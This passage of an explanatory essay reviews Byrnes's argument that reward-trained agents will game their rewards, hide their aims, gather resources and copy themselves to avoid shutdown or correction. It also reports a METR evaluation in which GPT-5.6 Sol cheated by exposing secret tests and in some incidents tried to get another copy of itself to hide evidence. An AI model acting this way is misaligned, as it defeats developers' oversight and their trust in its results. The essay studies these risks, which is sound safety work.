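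He then considers the two-level scheme, which he admits he may have misunderstood because the description is vague. He imagines 100 measurements, with the user's feedback setting the weight of each. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit" because a clever method of choosing the weights doesn't help if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every possible set of them.

Developers already deal with reward gaming by changing the reward and training again. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by going round in circles instead of finishing the course. Byrnes expects this kind of correction to keep working for some time, but it fails once an agent can plan well enough to foresee that its developers might switch it off or edit it. If such an agent wanted something its developers didn't, it could hide its aims, gather resources and copy itself to another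 computer without the developers seeing any behaviour to correct.

Byrnes thinks that even a perfect reward wouldn't be enough, because an agent chooses between plans with its value function, which may be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. His example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would produce a high reward in the brain, but the person has learned to value something else. This is good for the person, but it shows that a programmer can't count on an agent to want what it is rewarded for. Normally the agent would try a bad plan, get a low reward and correct its value function. If the plan was to rewrite the reward function, the correction would come too late.

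Byrnes makes a good case that an agent could game both the measurements and the feedback. His claim that every set of weights is dangerous is less well supported. He backs it with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he can't find a way to game. If nobody can meet the challenge, that shows nobody has a safe reward yet, but one may still exist. Byrnes thinks one probably exists, and is looking for it in the social drives that make most people care about others.

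The danger also depends on what the agent can do. A health app that can only send messages can't force people to exercise, though it could mislead them. Byrnes thinks relying on such limits is a bad plan, because developers would be trying to contain hostile agents that kept getting more capable. Rewarding an agent only for the next hour's results would give it less reason to seize control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

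### Replies to Byrnes

Sutton replied to the essay on X, where Byrnes responded. In public talks, Sutton has mostly questioned whether people should be afraid. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he called such fear "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people" who benefit from it. In another talk, which Byrnes quotes, Sutton said of the supposedly threatening AIs, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes rightly points out that the 2025 paper reasons at length about systems that don't exist yet. The motives of people who fear AI also don't affect whether an agent can game its reward.

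Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton also argued, in a 2023 discussion, that giving advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. Someone who holds that view may worry less about agents that people can't fully steer, but would still have to answer Byrnes's prediction that such agents would be indifferent to human welfare.

A reader commented under the essay that developers may have to solve reward gaming before they can build extremely capable agents, in which case the solution would also make those agents safer. This is plausible if gaming stops an agent from learning its task, but less so if a capable agent games its reward only when it can get away with it. Byrnes answered that flagrant cheating was a minor problem. If a model can learn that right answers are good, he wrote, it can learn that lying and cheating are bad. He expected companies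 to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model "in the very near future".

### A score that depends on cheating

Fourteen months later, cheating was still common enough to spoil a major evaluation. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

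| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. In some cases the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another case the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of its instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated.

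Software tests are a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense. METR was testing the model, not training it, so METR's results don't show why the model cheats. But if a developer had used these scores as rewards, every undetected cheat would have made cheating more likely. The checker that AlphaProof trained with is much harder to fool, but few tasks have one like it.

METR is partly reassured by how open the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had monitored the model's internal use, shared the incidents it found, and avoided training the model on how its written reasoning looked, because that training might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR thinks these practices would probably expose worse tendencies too. But in some incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model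 might just have learned to avoid detection. Byrnes likewise warns that developers could train away the warning signs and think they had solved the problem. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Whether human text makes an agent safer

METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning because language models reason largely in human language. That is one safety advantage of starting with text.

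Byrnes sees another advantage in pretraining, although he doesn't expect language models to lead to the most powerful AI. A model that reads a kind reply learns to produce one in the same situation, without needing a reward for kindness. He contrasts this with a person who has no social drives and sees a man queue for ice cream. That person learns how to get ice cream but feels no obligation to queue. Byrnes thinks a reinforcement-learning agent would learn from people in the same way. A language model's kindness is therefore some evidence that it will treat people well, whereas a purely reward-trained agent may be kind only because kindness has led to reward so far.

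Training on text also helps a model interpret instructions. A language model trained on enough text about fitness can tell that a person who wants to get fit isn't asking for a paint shaker. In a follow-up essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that failures of this kind will return because programmers write RL reward functions in code, not natural language. A developer could use a language model to judge the agent's results, but the agent might then learn to produce whatever the judge rated highly.

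Pretraining may make an agent more familiar without making it much safer. Human text contains fraud, flattery and threats as well as kindness, and a friendly manner doesn't show how a model will behave when it could gain by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated despite being a language model. Byrnes also saw small but growing amounts of callous behaviour in language models as companies used more reinforcement learning.

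Both views could be right at different stages of training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed models less than supervised fine-tuning did, so decent habits learned from text may well survive a short round of reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that they would survive years of it. If agents come to learn mostly from experience, as Silver and Sutton predict, the protection from human text will probably weaken. Ineffable Intelligence reportedly plans to start an agent from random weights, which would leave it without that protection.
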